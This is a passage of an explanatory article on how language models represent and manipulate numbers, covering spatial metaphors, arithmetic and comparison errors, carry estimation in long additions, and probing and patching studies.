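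Storan and colleagues did something similar for the night sky. They built word embeddings from four old astronomy books, about 131,000 tokens in all. The embeddings placed celestial objects in roughly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity to the true directions of .55, where 1 is perfect. Authors mention objects together when the objects are close in the sky, so the text contains information about their positions, and the embeddings capture some of it.

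A map and a number line could have the same kind of geometry for unrelated reasons. Unlike states and stars, whose positions people write about, the number 36 has no position in space. If space plays a part in how models represent numbers, it is probably because of how people talk about numbers.

### Numbers that soar and plunge

English speakers often describe a change in quantity as motion. In *Numbers skyrocket in English but increase in Spanish*, Alcaraz Carrión, Valenzuela and Alibali (2025) studied 1,472 English passages and their Spanish translations. The passages came mainly from United Nations and European Union documents and film subtitles, and each English passage used one of eight verbs to describe a numerical change: "skyrocket", "surge", "spike", "soar", "drop", "plummet", "plunge" or "fall".

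The translators often dropped the motion. For the four verbs of increase, they kept it in 44% of cases and used a plain word for quantity, such as *aumentar* ("increase"), in 47%. For the four verbs of decrease, the figures were 50% and 44%. The team writes in its abstract that the path of motion was always present in the Spanish, but its results contradict this. When translators kept the motion of a verb of increase, they still lost its direction in over a third of cases, as when "skyrocketing" unemployment became "galloping" unemployment.

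Text therefore contains plenty of spatial language about numbers, and the amount varies between languages. But because the team chose passages with motion verbs, their figures don't show how common such language is overall. This language also differs somewhat from the path metaphor, since soaring prices move upwards over time, whereas in Lakoff and Núñez's account 3 + 4 is a walk away from an origin. A model could learn to associate "more" with "up" without learning to add by moving.

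The translations also suggest that the motion may matter little to the number line. In one of the English passages, illiteracy falls from 64 per cent to 20 per cent. The translator's choice of "fell", "went down" or "decreased" changes the spatial words near the numbers, but 64 and 20 still appear together in the same sentence.

### Asking models about spatial schemas

Wicke and Wachowiak (2024), in *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*, tested whether models share people's sense of the spatial schemas behind words. They repeated three older psychology experiments with GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2 models, all now several generations old. In one of the original experiments, people rated how strongly phrases containing "stand", such as "stand at attention", relate to schemas like verticality and balance. In another, they rated phrases containing "on", and in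 the third, they matched verbs such as "lifted" to arrows pointing up, down, left or right.

GPT-4's ratings for the "stand" phrases had an average correlation of about .6 with people's. On the arrow task, its choices between horizontal and vertical matched people's less closely when it was given the original pictures (a correlation of about .57) than when the arrows were typed characters (about .82). Two open vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, showed no correlation with people.

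None of the experiments was about numbers, and none of the schemas that people rated was a path. The closest phrase was "the barometer stands at 30 inches", where the number is literally a height. People rated its verticality 4.71 out of 7 on average, and GPT-4 rated it 1. One phrase is weak evidence, particularly because GPT-4 rated the phrases one at a time and tended to use the ends of the scale. The experiments also measure what a model says about words, which can be very different from what happens inside it, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 showed.

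Training on images doesn't necessarily give a model a spatial sense of number. *SPACENUM* (2026) tested vision-language models on numbers that describe positions and movements in simulated scenes, and found that the models largely failed to connect the numbers to their spatial meaning, often relying on superficial cues.

Other researchers have adapted tests of the SNARC effect, people's association of small numbers with the left, for language models. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) describes prompts that ask a model to answer "left" or "right" depending on whether a number is odd or even, or small or large, and the same prompts with "down" and "up". Word frequencies could bias a model's answers, and they may also explain some of the effect in people. Hutchinson and Louwerse, in *Language statistics explain the spatial-numerical association of response codes*, report that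 the frequencies of number words and numerals mirrored the effect in their participants' response times.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Word counts could make a spatial origin unnecessary, or they could be how text passes on the human spatial metaphor. The metaphor doesn't help explain the circles, because people don't speak of 7, 17 and 27 as in the same place, the digit circles change with the base, and the circle of months remains even without any links between months.

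The origin of the magnitude axis is less clear. Numbers of similar size appear in similar contexts, which could be enough to put them in order. But people also describe numbers as high, low or close to each other, which might lead a model to connect its number line to its representation of physical space. That connection could exist even if the line would have formed without it.

A researcher could test this by training a copy of the same model on each of three versions of a text. The first would be unaltered. The second would describe quantities without spatial words, so that prices increase instead of rising. The third would reverse the spatial words for quantities only, so that a price "falls" from 36 to 59 while a lift still rises from the ground floor. Fu and colleagues' experiments show that training several altered copies of a modest model is practical.

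The researcher would then find the direction in the hidden states that separates high places from low ones, using sentences without numbers, such as ones about attics and cellars. Pushing a number's hidden state along this direction might change the model's answer when asked which of two numbers is larger. As a control, the researcher would do the same with the direction that separates loud sounds from quiet ones. If height had no more effect than loudness, the model would be using a general representation of more and less for different quantities, rather than a specifically spatial one.

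If models learn the metaphor from text, pushing a number "upwards" should make a model trained on the unaltered text treat it as larger, and a model trained on the reversed text treat it as smaller. The push should have less effect on a model trained on the neutral text. If the number line also depends on the metaphor, models trained on the neutral text should have a less regular line and make more mistakes when comparing and adding numbers.

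The reversed text matters because removing spatial words may not remove the link between numbers and height. Words such as "peak", "ladder" and "graph" could preserve it, just as "ski" and "hurricane" preserved the circle of months. *Exploring Systematic Spatial Association Effects Arising from Language Experience Alone* (2025) uses a text-based model to score how strongly words with no spatial meaning are associated with up or down, and similar scores for numbers would show how much of the link remained. Reversing the metaphor gives a clearer prediction than removing it. If the upward push then had the opposite effect, but the model added as well as before, it would have learned the metaphor without needing it for arithmetic.

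## What arithmetic and ordering errors reveal

That experiment would require training new models. Errors are easier to collect, because anyone can give an existing model sums and check its answers. Each account of how models handle numbers predicts different mistakes. The correct answer to 257 + 344 is 601, and for each account the table gives a wrong answer that would fit it.

| How the model handles numbers | Its errors should | Example |
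|---|---|---|
| As places on a line | be close in value | 598 |
| As separate digits | have most digits right | 641 |
| As strings of characters | be close in spelling | 6001 |
| By combining rules of thumb | satisfy the rules it has | 591 |

The first answer is only 3 away from 601 but shares no digits with it. The second is 40 away but has only one wrong digit. The third is about ten times too large but has just one extra character. The last satisfies the rules "about 600" and "ends in 1", and a model with no rule for the tens digit might produce it.

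The predictions overlap, though. Someone who adds in columns and forgets to carry the 1 from 7 + 4 will also write 591.

### Numbers as values and as strings

The digits 911 can be a quantity in one text and a telephone number in another. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, tested whether models distinguish these uses. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999.

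The team then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One was edit distance, the number of characters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. The other was a numerical distance based on logarithms,

*d* = 1 − exp(−|log *x* − log *y*|),

which equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. By edit distance, 100 and 200 are close and 199 and 200 are far apart. By numerical distance, it is the other way round.

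The table shows the share of the variance in the ratings that each distance explained, averaged over the models. In two versions of the prompt, the team put the numbers inside int() or str(), which programmers use to mark whole numbers and text.

| Prompt | Both distances | Numerical only | Edit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | .73 | .61 | .21 |
| Marked as whole numbers | .72 | .65 | .16 |
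| Marked as text | .62 | .41 | .31 |

Edit distance adds about .12 to what numerical distance explains when the numbers are unmarked, .08 when the prompt marks them as whole numbers and .21 when it marks them as text. So context changes how much spelling matters, but spelling still matters when the numbers are marked as whole numbers. It matters more in unfamiliar notation. In base 4, edit distance explained slightly more of the larger Llama's ratings than numerical distance did (.37 against .34), but in base 10 it explained far less (.11 against .78).

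A person could reasonably call 100 and 200 "similar" because they look alike, so the team also set a task with a right answer. The model has to choose which of two test tubes, one at 685 parts per million and one at 791, is closer to the required concentration of 785. The smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, wrongly chose the tube with the similar-looking number in 37% of cases, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. The 70-billion-parameter Llama made this error in 11% and 19% of cases, and GPT-4o in 0.02% and 0.4%.

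These figures probably overstate the effect of spelling. The wrong tube always resembled the target, so every mistake counted as string bias, and a model that chose at random would score 50% for it. A better test would also offer 690 against 791. Both 685 and 690 are about 100 away from 785, but 690 shares no digits with it. If the model chose 685 more often than 690, spelling would be the likely reason.

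### A noisy carry in long additions

People who add in columns work from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to anticipate carries from later columns. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and sometimes misjudge it.

The main experiments tested Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, on sums of three 10-digit numbers. It got 28% of the sums completely right. Of its 705 errors at the fifth digit of the answer, 657 were off by exactly one.

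Wen and colleagues give an example with longer numbers, 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401. The answer is 1315288899060, but the model wrote 1315289000060. The first wrong digit is in the millions column, where it wrote 9 instead of 8. The parts of the three numbers to the right of that column add up to 899,060, just short of the million needed to carry a 1. They call this amount, expressed as 0.899 of a million, the carry potential. The correct carry is its whole-number part, 0, but the model acted as if it were 1.

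In their account, the model perceives the carry potential with a random error that has a standard deviation of σ, then rounds down. If δ is the fractional part of the true potential, the probability of a wrong carry is

*P* = *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ),

where *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The first term covers cases where the estimate falls below the correct whole number, and the second covers cases where it reaches the next one. For three numbers, a σ of about 0.05 fitted the errors best, with an *R*² of .80. It rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. With these values, the formula predicts the following error rates.

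| Carry potential | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| 0.99 | 42% | 47% | 48% |

The formula also fitted the errors of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, with an *R*² of about .7.

A model that looked only one column ahead would make many of its errors in the same places, because when the next column adds up to 9, whether it carries depends on columns further right. But looking only one column ahead can't explain the example. The column to the right of the millions adds up to 7 and can receive a carry of at most 2, so that column alone was enough to show that nothing would carry into the millions.

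Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's final-layer state along the direction from its average when correctly producing a 4 to its average when correctly producing a 5. In their examples, smaller pushes changed the answer when the state was close to a carry boundary. But this push would favour 5 over 4 whatever the reason for the original answer, so the result is weak evidence about carrying.

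They have better evidence that the carry is the weak point. They trained one probe to read the sum of the current column and another to read the carry potential, then calculated the next digit from the two readings. The calculated digit was right 96.0% of the time when they replaced the carry reading with the true carry, but only 90.5% of the time when they replaced the column reading with the true sum.

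If this account is right, the model uses something like a position on a line only to decide whether to carry. A mistake in that decision affects a single column, so the answer may be off by ten or by a billion.

### Multiplication

Multiplication also involves carrying, so the same noise might explain its errors. *Close enough?*, from October 2026, tested this with 16,991 problems, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four. Five small models had to answer without writing out any steps. The last column of the table shows how often a wrong tens digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one.

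| Model | Correct answers | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

A model that picked wrong digits at random would get the parity right 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits have the same parity as the right one. Gemma and Llama were close to this figure, but nearly all of Qwen3.5-2B's 3,542 wrong tens digits had the right parity.

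The carry formula did not transfer to two-digit multiplications in Qwen3.5-2B, where it fitted the errors worse than a flat line. One reason may be that multiplication produces much larger carries. In 99 × 99, the tens column carries 17, while a sum of three numbers never carries more than 2. Errors in the highest columns looked more like carry errors, with 64% of wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column off by one. Only the largest problems have those columns, so these figures are based on less data.

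*Close enough?* links the parity pattern to the periodic features that other researchers found. The link needs an extra step, because a period-2 circle for a whole number records only whether its last digit is odd. To keep the parity of the tens digit, a model would need a separate parity feature for each digit, or a wave with a period of 20. The study looked only at Qwen's answers, so it can't show whether it has either.

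Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Such small errors don't by themselves show that the model uses a magnitude axis, because errors in low columns are small however the model represents numbers. For example, changing the tens digit of 4898 can alter its value by at most 90, which is less than 2%.

### Why 9.11 can look larger than 9.9

*Number Cookbook* (2024) lists the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 among the surprising errors of otherwise capable models. Comparing the decimals digit by digit would avoid the mistake, because 1 is less than 9 in the first decimal place. A model would make this mistake if it treated the digits after the point as whole numbers and compared 11 with 9. Software versions are correctly compared this way, so version 9.11 comes after version 9.9.

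Tokenization is a common explanation for why language models judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, but models that read one digit at a time can make the same kind of mistake. According to the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), models often read 9.11 as the tokens "9", "." and "11", and so compare 11 with 9. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, which reads numbers digit by digit. Asked to compare 9.11 with 9.8, it stated in its reasoning that 11 is greater than 8 and chose 9.11.

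The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a model compares numbers correctly. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama 3.1 8B which of 9.8 and 9.11 is bigger. The model was always wrong when the prompt used a question-and-answer format and always right when the prompt was a plain sentence ending in "Answer:". Both prompts used the same numbers, so the way the tokenizer splits them can't be the whole cause of the error.

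Sandoval then copied the output of the attention step in layer 10 from the plain prompt to the question-and-answer prompt, which corrected the answer. Copying it the other way produced the error. The same edit in layer 9 or 11 did not work. This suggests that the prompt's format affects how the model handles the numbers by layer 10, but the experiment doesn't show what the model does differently.

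Sandoval ran each test 1,000 times, but his settings should make the model give the same answer every time, so the repetitions add little evidence. He also reports that any eight of the layer's even-numbered attention heads could correct the answer, while the odd-numbered ones never could. This result is surprising because the numbering of heads is arbitrary, and it needs independent replication.

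His tests of other pairs are more useful for comparing explanations. The table adds how much larger the larger number is.

| Pair | Difference | Llama's answer in the question-and-answer format |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 7.8% | Wrong |
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 7.6% | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 7.1% | Right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 4.6% | Right |
| 7.9 and 7.85 | 0.6% | Right |

The model failed on the two pairs that were furthest apart. If it were misjudging positions on a line, it should have been most likely to fail on the closest pair, 7.9 and 7.85. If it always read the decimals as whole numbers, it should have got all five pairs wrong. Both failures involve a number ending in ".11", so the model may have learned something particular to such numbers, perhaps from dates or versions, but five pairs are too few to tell. The two errors may also have different causes, since the correction at layer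 10 failed for 10.9 and 10.11.

### What models can do without writing out steps

Language models still can't reliably multiply long numbers without writing out their reasoning, even though they have helped to solve open problems in mathematics. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but even frontier models can't do five-digit ones. The small models that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2024 also got almost no five-digit multiplications right, so this limit has remained while models improved greatly at other tasks.

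Models also have a limit when they work out an order without writing. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that the best models can reliably keep track of information through five or six links. The task resembles following a chain of facts from Leo to Zoe, though it doesn't test sorting, for which recent figures are scarce. A model with that limit could probably put a few people in order without writing, but not a few dozen.

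Other failures may be disappearing. GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong test tube. The clearest demonstrations of the decimal mistake come from models released in 2024, so they don't show that current frontier models still make it.

In everyday use, written reasoning and calculators hide many of these limits. A chatbot that runs a short program to multiply two five-digit numbers will give the right product even if its hidden states contain no usable number line. Written steps help because the model can save each intermediate result as text, but it can still get a step wrong. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B used long multiplication to multiply 62 by 79. It wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898.

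Counting can go wrong in a similar way. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash began to make mistakes when counting long lists, and 32 of its 47 errors were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was always right. The pattern also appeared when the model answered in words, as in "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297, so the error doesn't come from writing the final digits. The model may have lost a hundred while counting in its written reasoning. Gemma 4, which answered immediately, was most often exactly ten too low.

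### Which account the errors favour

Errors in exact arithmetic best fit the idea that models represent each digit separately. Counts that are wrong by exactly 100 share most of their digits with the right answer, as did most of the wrong sums that Levy and Geva collected from Llama. Errors in long additions also fall in particular columns, though a continuous estimate of the carry may cause them. Rules of thumb could produce many of the same errors, since a rule for the last digit and a rule for the size would leave the middle digits uncertain. A number's spelling seems to matter more for judging similarity, and perhaps for comparing decimals, than for adding.

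The idea that models calculate by moving along a single line explains the errors worst, because it doesn't account for errors of exactly 10 or 100. Models may still use a line to estimate rough size and get the digits another way, in which case most errors would be in the digits.

A single wrong answer can fit every account. Qwen's answer of 4858 instead of 4898 was within 1% of the right value, had one wrong digit, was one edit away in spelling and satisfied the rules "about 4,900" and "ends in 8". The wrong tens digit also had the right parity. Only a large collection of errors, on problems where the accounts predict different mistakes, could favour one account over another.

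Even a large collection of errors may reveal more about a model's procedure than about how it represents numbers. For example, missed carries produce the same wrong sums however the model stores its digits. A model may also represent the numbers correctly and make the error afterward. Yuchi and colleagues found that models' stated comparisons got worse as the numbers got longer, while probes of their hidden states remained accurate.

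Patching can show which explanation of an error is correct. Llama's mistakes on months after December had two possible explanations, and patching showed that the model had added ordinary numbers.
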